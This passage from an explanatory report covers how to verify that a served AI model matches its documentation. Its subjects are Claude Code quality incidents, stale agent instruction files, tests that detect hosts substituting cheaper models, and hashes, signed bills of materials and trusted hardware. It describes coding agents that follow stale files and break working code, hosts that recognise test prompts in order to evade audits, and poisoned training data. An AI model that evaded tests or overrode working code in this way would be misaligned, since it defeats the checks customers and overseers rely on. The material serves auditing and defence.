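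The routing fault affected people unevenly, which averages hid. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A checker who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. Anthropic attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone, so a model card for Sonnet 4 would have been as accurate in late August as in July.

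### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next round of complaints was about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traced them to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits in internal tests |
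| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices; no score published |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. It explained the change in a dialog inside the product, and most users kept the new default. Many then found Claude Code less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high setting. (Opus 4.7 now starts one level higher still.)

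The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Instead it did so at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

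The line in the system prompt was an instruction to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found the 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run such tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to introduce risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same build as the public.

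The weights and the API never changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also reports. A card that described only Opus 4.6 would therefore have stayed accurate. If it had given a score at high effort, a tester could have confirmed it through the API in March, even though most Claude Code users were running the model at medium effort. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmarks run with an older system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users.

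Outsiders detected a change before Anthropic explained it. Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and research it less. But it is hard to work out causes from such files. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, Laurenzo dated the decline in reasoning to the start of the year, whereas the first of Anthropic's three changes came in March. Anthropic had also made Claude's reasoning less visible to users, so part of the apparent decline may be a change in what the program displayed. Another user reported that the length limit was still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. Settling that would require a record of the exact prompt each build sent.

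### How often documentation goes stale

Drift is easier to measure in open-source software, because the code, its documentation and dated earlier versions of both are public. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) used a program to extract the names of functions, variables and similar items from a project's documentation and check them against this history. The program flagged a name as outdated if the code had contained it when someone last updated the document but no longer did.

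Of 918 popular projects with names the program could match, 265 (28.9%) had at least one outdated reference. On average, the references had been out of date for 4.7 years. Software often fails visibly when it calls a function that no longer exists, but a manual that mentions the function produces no error message.

The same problem affects the files that developers write for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which describe a project's structure and conventions. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran the 2022 checker on 612 of these files from 356 repositories. They found that 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) were stale, and that 23.0% of the repositories had at least one stale reference. The percentage of repositories is much higher because each had about 51 references on average, and a single stale one was enough for the repository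 to count.

Both figures are rough. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 (64%) to be stale. The rest were false alarms or unclear cases, often ordinary words that the program had mistaken for code. But the method also misses any reference added after the file was first created. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, got higher figures by looking for broken file paths in 452 popular repositories. In the median agent file that named any paths, between 9.5% and 22% of them were broken, depending on what counted as a path. This measure also includes paths that never existed, and a broken path doesn't necessarily mean that the instruction around it is wrong.

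Checking that a documented name still exists in the code doesn't show whether its value has changed. Suppose the insurance vendor's documentation says that payments above REVIEW_LIMIT, set at €500, go to a person. If an engineer changes the limit to €800, the name is still in the code, so the checker reports no error. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Similarly, Claude Code still had a reasoning-effort setting after 4 March, but its default value was different. To catch such changes, a checker has to compare values or run the system and test its behaviour.

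With coding agents, a stale document can also alter the system it describes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. A file might tell the agent to report progress with "print" while all the code used "logging". Both are valid in Python, so a search for missing names would not detect the conflict.

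Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu think the agents treat the file as an instruction and the code merely as information. When they added a sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code priority, 91.4% of choices followed the code. This is an easy remedy when the code is right and the file is old, but it would be the wrong one when the file sets a rule that the code has broken.

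### Automatic maintenance

People forget to update documents, so some researchers have built software that updates them or reminds people to. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) describes an early example, a tool released for the code-hosting site GitHub. Whenever someone proposes a change to a project's code, the tool scans the documentation for outdated names. It can catch a deleted function on the day of the deletion, but not a limit whose value has changed.

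Language models can compare meaning as well as names. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes AI agents that Amazon tried out on the support queue of an internal service for analysing experiments. When a user submitted a question, one agent drafted an answer from the documentation alone, and an engineer also answered. A second agent compared the two answers and recorded anything in the engineer's that the documentation lacked. A third drafted a correction to the documentation, usually in under five minutes, and a person had to approve it before publication.

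Over 43 days the system handled 499 questions and found 92 gaps. For 35 of the gaps, Masoero had the agent answer the original question again from the corrected documents. A panel of three language models, without being told which answer was newer, preferred the new one in 71.4% of cases. Because there were so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from 54.9% to 83.7%, and the test didn't cover new questions on the same topics. Masoero also didn't measure how long people spent reviewing the drafts, so the system may not save work overall.

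Over 90% of the gaps were topics that the documents did not cover, so the trial is weak evidence about repairing outdated text. Masoero considers drift hardest to find when a code change alters what the service does, no user asks about it, and nobody corrects a wrong answer. The system has a separate agent for this, which looks at each code change, finds the documents that describe that code, and uses a language model to check whether they are still right. It found no gaps in the 43 days. Perhaps there were none to find, but the agent could check only the 21 documents on a hand-kept list and the 18 code packages on a watchlist.

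In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of responsible-AI tools and methods and found that the tools and methods rarely connect signals from a running system with records of how it was built and with evidence of compliance. The insurance vendor would face a further obstacle because M runs on another firm's servers. A tool that monitored the vendor's code would miss a routing fault on those servers or a different model served under M's name.

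## Testing from outside which model is being served

Model substitution means serving a different model, or an altered version, under the name of the documented one. Providers usually do it for money, because a smaller model costs less to run and the customer still pays for the larger one. The customer sees only text and a model name. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is only the provider's claim, and that the provider also controls the name returned with each answer. A log in which every line reads "M version 3" is therefore weak evidence that M version 3 wrote the answers.

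Open-weight models are especially exposed because anyone may download and serve them, but few customers can afford to, so most rent them from hosting firms. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest recommended installation of one such model, Kimi K2, takes 16 graphics processors. Suppose for now that M's developer has published the weights and that the insurance vendor rents M from a cheap host.

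### What the tester has to decide

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and together these probabilities form its output distribution. Let P_spec be the output distribution of the documented model with its documented settings, and P_alt that of a cheaper model. If the host sends a share ρ of requests to the cheaper model, customers receive answers from a mixture:

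Q = (1 − ρ) · P_spec + ρ · P_alt

An honest host has ρ = 0. The tester can't observe ρ, the weights or the servers. The tester can only send prompts, read the replies, and judge whether they could all have come from P_spec.

A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest host, and its power is the probability that it flags a host that is substituting another model. Both figures are needed to judge a test, because one that never flags any host has a false-alarm rate of zero but no power. Power depends on ρ, on how different the two models are, and on the number of requests.

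### Comparing a host with a reference copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The tester needs a reference copy of the model, run from the published weights.

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, which the model had to continue.
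2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the host and ten from the reference copy, with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average this count over pairs within the host's answers, over pairs within the reference answers, and over pairs with one answer from each. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
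5. Shuffle the labels "host" and "reference" at random many times, and repeat the calculation each time. Flag the host if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one.

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average. If a host answer and a reference answer also agree at 12 on average, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they agree at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Shuffling the labels shows how large a result can get by chance, because the labels would be arbitrary if both sources were the same.

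In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, including quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time) and watermarking (biasing the choice of words so that the host can later recognise its own output). It had much less power to detect a 16-bit copy, which differs very little from the full-precision original. The test detected extra training in more than half of trials, even when the training was on computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester may not need to guess where an altered model has changed.

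Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is a host's address for one model) that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them and cost less than $1 per endpoint. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag one or two of 31 endpoints that all used Meta's weights, so most of the 11 probably did differ from those weights. Some were further from the reference than a different model would have been. But the test doesn't reveal the cause, and a badly set option can produce as large a difference as fraud.

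### How many requests a test needs

Small shares of substituted traffic are expensive to detect. Suppose the tester has a check that examines one answer at a time, and that it flags 5% of M's answers and 40% of the cheaper model's. If the host substitutes 10% of requests, the check will flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% of all answers. The tester has to tell 8.5% from 5%, and the number of requests this takes is approximately

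n = [ (z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the flag rate for an honest host, 0.05, and p₁ is the rate with substitution, 0.085. The z values come from the normal distribution. For a test that accuses 5% of honest hosts, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842. The formula gives 287 requests, or about 290. In 290 answers, an honest host would have 14.5 flagged on average and the substituting host about 25. The tester would raise the alarm at roughly 21 flagged answers.

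If the host substitutes another model on only 1% of requests, the flag rate is 5.35% and the test needs about 24,500 requests. That is about 85 times as many as it needs at 10% substitution, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two flag rates.

The calculation assumes that the tester knows the honest rate exactly. If the tester estimates it from an equal number of reference answers, the 10% case takes about 630 requests to each side. Honest hosts may also have different rates, which is a bigger problem. If a host's settings made the check flag 7% of M's own answers, the 290-request test would wrongly fail that host nearly half the time. Sending more requests would make this worse, and a 24,500-request test would wrongly fail it practically every time.

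A host that passes the test may still be substituting another model for some requests. A host with 14 flags in 290 answers looks exactly like an honest one, but at 95% confidence it could be substituting up to about 7% of requests.

### Quantised copies, mixed traffic and recognised tests

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. This fails to detect a quantised copy, which gives the same name as the original, and it fails against any host that adds a system prompt telling the model to call itself M. Benchmark scores are not much better, because a good quantised copy may lose less than a point, and M's score on test T can vary by more than that between two runs of the unmodified model.

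Some services return each token's probability along with the text, and a tester with a reference copy of the model can compare these probabilities directly with the copy's. The probabilities are stronger evidence than text alone, but many services don't return them. Wu and colleagues treat them as a secondary check because the host supplies them.

Even tests that compare whole distributions have trouble detecting a host that substitutes another model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed asking the host for one answer per prompt and ranking it among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the host runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later compared this test with an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' two-sample test, giving each 200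 requests and setting both to tolerate the ordinary differences between honest hosts. Neither ever detected a host that substituted 10% of its traffic. Mei and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their main version of the two-sample test used only two answers per prompt. With ten, which is closer to the original design, it still detected nothing at substitution rates up to 25%.

A host that recognises the test can defeat it. Wu and colleagues describe a host that sends likely test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. If the questions are public, the host needs only a list of them, and the tester's requests then have ρ = 0, so no sample size can reveal the substitution. Secret questions work until they leak or the host spots a pattern. *Ventor-QTest* adds a secret random element to some prompts so that a host can't prepare answers in advance, but the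 host can still read each prompt and guess its purpose.

The best defence is to make tests look like normal use. Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary user prompts for this reason, though they did not try their test against a provider that fully knew the method. The insurance vendor could resend old cases, with personal details changed, at random times and from the same account as its live traffic. The host would find these hard to pick out, but the vendor could not use standard benchmarks with published answers.

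### Allowing for differences between honest hosts

Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested a DeepSeek model on DeepSeek's own service and on six outside hosts. They sent each of 12 prompts many times, collected one-token answers, and compared each answer's frequency with the probability that DeepSeek's service reported for it. The answers from DeepSeek's service matched those probabilities, but the answers from all six outside hosts differed from them by far more than chance would explain.

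It is unlikely that all six were cheating. The differences had little detectable connection with the hosts' accuracy on graduate-level science questions, although seven routes are too few to settle that. Wu and colleagues say that text alone can't show which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose.

A host's outputs can differ from the reference model's for many innocent reasons. Hosts choose their own temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and may exclude unlikely words. Some apply penalties that discourage repetition, some add a default system prompt, and they use different serving software. Few document these choices. If a test compares a host with just one reference setup, an undocumented penalty will therefore look like evidence of fraud.

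API-TAIL, a method Mei and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on the different patterns that temperature changes and model substitution produce in a host's answers. Raising the temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising. If the host instead sends 20 of 200 requests to a cheaper model, the other 180 answers stay normal, while some of the 20 contain words the real model would hardly ever have used.

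The tester first runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model. For every token, the copy gives a surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability and is therefore high for unlikely tokens. It also gives the surprisal to expect on average at that point, and the variance. The score for the whole answer is

z = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) / √(total variance)

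An answer typical of the model scores near 0, and one with a score of 3 is about three standard deviations more surprising than expected. Next, the tester looks for the single temperature, between 0.30 and 1.80, at which the scores of all 200 answers add up closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings on the batch as a whole. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3.

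To decide how many are too many, the tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate setups that vary in temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision. For each setup, the tester finds the count that an honest batch would exceed no more than 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts as the limit. In the experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. The range of setups matters because leaving out the penalties raised the false-alarm rate for short answers from the developer's own endpoint to 26.9%.

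Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts. On the 26 endpoints they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069 and was below 0.01 for most. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. The table shows the power with 200 requests when 10% of the answers came from the substitute.

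| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
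| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, a strong result for a test that cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. All three failures involved the previous release of the claimed model. With long answers from the developer's platform, power stayed at or below 0.07 even when a quarter of the traffic was substituted and the tester sent 400 requests. This limits the test's use for checking documentation, because a system card that specifies "version 3" is meant to rule out version 2.

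The false-alarm figure also needs careful interpretation. Mei and colleagues set aside ten endpoints as special cases because they used very low precision, added a system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One host that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. A tester who did not know about the prompt might have concluded that the host had substituted another model. The "honest" label for the 26 endpoints is based on their own descriptions and a brief check of their settings, so it is not certain that all 26 served the right model. If one did not, its low flag rate means the test failed to detect the wrong model. A customer who tested an endpoint with a false-alarm rate of 0.069 every week would expect three or four false alarms a year.

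Other methods also try to distinguish a replaced model from changed settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that flagged 78% of cases in which a host had completely replaced the model, but only 8% of cases in which it had slightly changed the temperature. The method flagged 60% of cases in which a host had set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely word.

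### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

The insurance vendor may care less about whose weights are on the server than about whether the assistant works. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes a test for the latter. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company wrote that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. The first version of the test focused on tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to use software such as a search engine or a payment function. The current version, released with the K2.6 model and described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, has six checks.

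| Check | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings; a host must pass before the other checks begin |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, as a five-minute first test |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares images correctly for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Long mathematical answers, which expose memory faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss |
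| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools when it should, and in a valid format |
| SWE-Bench | A complete programming task; Moonshot has not published this check |

According to EvalScope's *k2 verifier* page, the tester checks tool calls by replaying a fixed set of conversations and comparing the host's responses with those of Moonshot's official service. The main score, F1, combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made and the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. A separate score records whether the calls have the right format. The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

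Moonshot found widespread differences between hosts, and others have also reported large gaps. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison published a chart by the testing firm Artificial Analysis comparing hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On the same mathematics test, six hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and the lowest host 36.7%. A customer who chose a host by the model's published score could have been badly misled, even if the model card was accurate.

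Many of the causes of odd scores are innocent. Moonshot traced a large part of the odd scores it investigated to wrong sampling settings, and its own service now enforces the right ones when the model reasons before answering. *The Benchmark Gap*, by the hosting firm Fireworks AI, adds that an overloaded system can return failures marked as successes, which look like the model's mistakes. A format checker can also reject valid output because the fields come in an unexpected order.

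vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one such case in detail. vLLM is free software for serving models, and an engineer used it to run Kimi K2 from Moonshot's published weights. The official service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on the test set. The engineer's copy made 218.

The main fault was in the template that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options explicitly listed in the template's code, so it dropped the one that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model often just continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a format the template could not handle, which put stray code into the prompt. The program that read the model's tool calls crashed on identifiers in an unexpected style and threw away otherwise usable calls. After Moonshot corrected the template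 and settings files it publishes with the weights, the copy made about 1,000 valid calls (the article gives both 1,007 and 971).

More than 300 invalid calls remained because the model sometimes called tools that were not available in the current conversation. Moonshot's official service prevents this with software called the Enforcer, which limits the model to tools in the request. The service also rewrites old tool-call identifiers before the model sees them. Neither feature is in the weights, so a host could serve exactly the right weights and still do worse than the official service. A description of "Kimi K2" based on the official service would then be wrong for that host's product.

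Passing the checks doesn't prove that the weights are right. A different model could pass if it handled the same tasks well enough, and a dishonest host could recognise the questions because they are public. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the standard. That is reasonable for a developer who wants other firms to run its model properly, but a buyer might want a second opinion. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* offers one for several open-weight models. The firm runs its own reference copy with the developer's recommended settings, publishes those settings, and reports each host's score as a percentage of the reference with a margin of error.

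### Closed models

In the original insurance case, M's developer keeps the weights private and runs the model itself. The tester can't install a reference copy, which rules out API-TAIL, the rank test and any comparison with published weights.

It is still possible to test a reseller by comparing its service with the developer's own. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) do this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, their method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would have a 5% chance of raising none. But the detection record is impressive, and the vendor could use such a test if it bought access to M through a reseller.

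The same test can't check the developer. If the developer quietly moved all customers from version 3 to a cheaper model, a reseller and the official service would still match, because both would have changed. The vendor could compare M's answers now with answers it saved in the spring. A difference would show that something had changed, but a match would show only that the service was the same as in the spring, when it might already not have been version 3. Running test T again would show whether the service still scores about 94%, although another model might score that too.

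Checking is easier if the developer cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark in the short reasoning summaries that some services show beside their answers. Before launch, an auditor picks a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts the words in published summaries to tell which registered model wrote them. This worked well for swaps between model families and sizes, but less well after heavy rewriting of the summary. It also covers only the summary, so a provider could have the documented model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Signed evidence from the hardware could cover the answer as well, but this also requires the provider's help.

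### Why a match holds only for its date

All these tests sample a service during a particular period. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for changes over time. It sends an endpoint 800 very short requests every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set. When the researchers changed the model, its version, its precision or the serving software, the next check detected it. A cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

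In November 2025, researchers monitored several hosts of the same Kimi K2 release. Moonshot's service did not change, while DeepInfra's changed at almost every check. A customer who had matched DeepInfra's endpoint to a reference copy in the morning would have had little reason to rely on that result by evening. In December, the researchers' system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. Parasail's customers were still getting the same model under the same name, but its output was measurably different.

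Artificial Analysis dates every result in its index and calls them snapshots. A careful tester would also record the endpoint, the prompts, the settings and the reference used, because hosts may send different customers to different servers, as happened in Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025.

Frequent monitoring shortens the gaps between tests, but the vendor has to start it before anything goes wrong. If €2,000 goes to a stranger's account on a Tuesday afternoon, nobody can later send test prompts to the servers as they were then. Even if a test on Wednesday finds the right model, the host could still have substituted another on Tuesday and then switched back.

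## Linking documents to files and running software

A firm that holds the files can offer better evidence than outsiders get by testing its service. It can link a document to exact files, to the computer that ran them, or to a single answer. The simplest method is to hash a file. The firm can then sign the hash and list it in a bill of materials. Trusted hardware can report which software it ran, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct. The later methods support stronger claims but require more resources, and all these methods need the firm's cooperation.

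### Hashes and signatures

A program hashes a file by reading all of it and computing a short code, called a hash. With SHA-256, which several of the systems below use, the hash has 256 bits whether the file is a one-line prompt or 15 gigabytes of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation and compare the hashes. Because the hash reveals practically nothing about a large file, a developer can publish the hash of secret weights.

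The checker has to trust the source of the reference hash. If an intruder replaces both the weights on a download site and the hash printed beside them, the check will still pass. A changed hash also doesn't show whether the change is important. An extra space in a prompt changes the hash as completely as a new payment limit does, and saving the same weights in another file format changes it too.

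A digital signature connects a hash to whoever controls a key. The signer combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces a file and its hash can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The checker has to trust that the public key belongs to the named firm and that the firm has kept the private key secret.

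A signature also doesn't establish when the vendor signed. After an accident in June, the vendor could write a new record, date it to March and sign it. To rule this out, the vendor can send each record's hash to an outside timestamping service as soon as it makes the record. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that such a timestamp shows only that the hash existed by a certain time, not when the recorded event took place.

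### A changed line in the insurance assistant's prompt

Suppose M is an open-weight model that the insurance vendor runs on its own servers, so the vendor has all the files. On 1 March, the vendor makes a record of release 12 of the assistant (the codes here are invented and shortened).

1. It hashes the weights and gets 3f9a.
2. It hashes the configuration and gets b27c.
3. It hashes the system prompt and gets 81d0.
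4. It writes the three codes into a record, with the release number, the date and the sentence "M version 3 scored 94% on test T".
5. It signs the record and gives a copy to the insurer.

In May an engineer edits one line of the prompt, "Send payments above €500 to a reviewer", changing €500 to €800. The new prompt's hash is c65e. An auditor with access to the vendor's servers then checks the files against the March record.

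| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the record | Passes | Nobody has changed the record |
| Hash of the weights | Passes | The record and the file both give 3f9a |
| Hash of the configuration | Passes | The record and the file both give b27c |
| Hash of the system prompt | Fails | The record gives 81d0, the file c65e |

The auditor now knows that the prompt has changed since March but the weights and configuration have not. If the vendor had hashed all three files together, the auditor would know only that something had changed. To find the altered line, the auditor needs a copy of the old prompt, and can confirm the copy is genuine by checking that its hash is 81d0. The hashes do not show whether anyone authorised the change.

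If the engineer had also replaced 81d0 with c65e in the record, the prompt would match the record but the signature check would fail. If the vendor had signed a new record in May, all four checks would pass against it, as they should after a properly documented change. But the signature on the March record would still be valid, so an auditor also has to find out which record is current.

None of these checks tests whether the 94% figure is accurate. If the vendor's staff had invented it, the signature would still be valid and the files would still match, because a matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged. The checks also cover only files on a disk, and the assistant may have loaded a different prompt from somewhere else.

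### Signed bills of materials

A real assistant has many more components, and several firms may supply them. An AI bill of materials lists the components and can give a hash for each, although many published lists leave out basic information. Two research projects, TAIBOM and AIBoMGen, add signatures to these lists but differ in who makes the record.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, a design for linking the records of separate organisations. The design has three basic kinds of object: data, code and AI systems. A training system combines datasets with training code to produce weights. A configuration record describes the weights, and this record and the code that runs the model make up the deployed system. Each important component has a hash, a version and a signature, and refers back to the components it came from. An auditor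 could start from the deployed assistant and follow signed links to the weights, the training code and the datasets.

TAIBOM's four main uses are declaring training data, looking for poisoned data, detecting tampering, and tracing software vulnerabilities. Tracing vulnerabilities may be the most practical, because when someone finds a flaw in a software library, a firm can list every model it trained or served with that library. TAIBOM is less help with poisoned data, which are training examples planted to make a model misbehave. A hash will expose examples added after the provider signed the dataset, but a dataset poisoned before signing will still have a valid signature.

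Users of TAIBOM have to trust the dataset providers, the signing authorities and the systems that hold the keys. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure". They leave withdrawing a compromised component's signatures to later work. For very large datasets, they suggest signing hashes of a sample of the data, which saves time but could miss changes outside the sample. They compare TAIBOM's features with those of model cards and two bill-of-materials standards, but report no tests of its overhead or its resistance to attack.

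*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform, built at Ghent University, that both trains the model and writes the record, so users need not rely on the developer's account of the training. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, which trains the model in an isolated software container and hashes the inputs and outputs.

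The worker then produces two files, and the platform signs both with one key of its own. The first is an attestation, a statement about what was run, in the in-toto format, which records the steps of a production process. The second is a bill of materials in CycloneDX, a common standard, and covers the dataset, model, settings, software environment and results. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures and compare any file with its recorded hash.

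Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype could not train a language model such as M, because it accepts only approved workflows for classification and regression. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version.

Making the record takes very little time. It took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3% of the training time for the shortest job and under 0.2% for the longest. Larger models take longer to hash, but they also take far longer to train.

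Vandendriessche and colleagues also went through the main kinds of attack on the platform.

| Attack | Main defences | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious input files | Safe loading, format checks, isolated containers | Poisoned or biased data in a valid format |
| Tampering with the training | Read-only containers with few privileges, a compulsory record for every job | Escape from a container, or a flaw in the interface |
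| Changing files after training | Hashes, signatures, restricted storage | Forgery with a stolen platform key |
| Unauthorised access | An outside login service | Use of a compromised login, since the prototype has no alarm for suspicious activity |

The paper reports that the platform reliably detects changed files, but doesn't give the number of attacks tested. The table is therefore better evidence of how the platform is designed than of how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

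AIBoMGen's record stops at the end of training. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends the bill of materials to the model's use. The paper's software works in secure computing environments for sensitive data, such as health records. It records the system's state before the model loads, while the model runs and after it finishes. The record contains hashes of the model file, the software container and the output, as well as the numerical precision and hardware.

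The output hash links a result to the version that produced it. If the insurance vendor kept such a record for every decision, an investigator could find out which model and container were in use when €2,000 went to a stranger's account. The format has no field for a system prompt, so the vendor would have to add one or store the prompt in the container.

Radanliev and colleagues used these records to rebuild software environments with 98.7% fidelity. In a test across several sites, three out of four produced identical containers. Checking the format of a record took a median of 47 milliseconds. The tests were controlled and partly simulated, and the main example was a small model that predicts cancer outcomes, so the figures may not carry over to a busy commercial service. The speed of the format check is also a poor measure of how much work real verification takes, because the checking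 program printed in the paper accepts any text as a hash and doesn't require a signature. Someone still has to hash the files and compare the results.

### Trusted hardware

A dishonest vendor could write M's hash in every record while running a cheaper model. Trusted hardware is meant to prevent this. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts, so that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or change its contents. The processor can also perform remote attestation, in which it signs a report on the software it has loaded so that a distant checker can verify the report.

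In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a version for language models that uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. For one of the insurance assistant's answers, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected environment.
2. The customer sends a question and a random number, which prevents the vendor from reusing an old report.
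3. The protected software hashes the weights and the question, runs the model and hashes the answer.
4. The hardware signs a report containing all these hashes and the random number.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with reference values. The graphics processor supplies a report on itself, which the checker verifies too.

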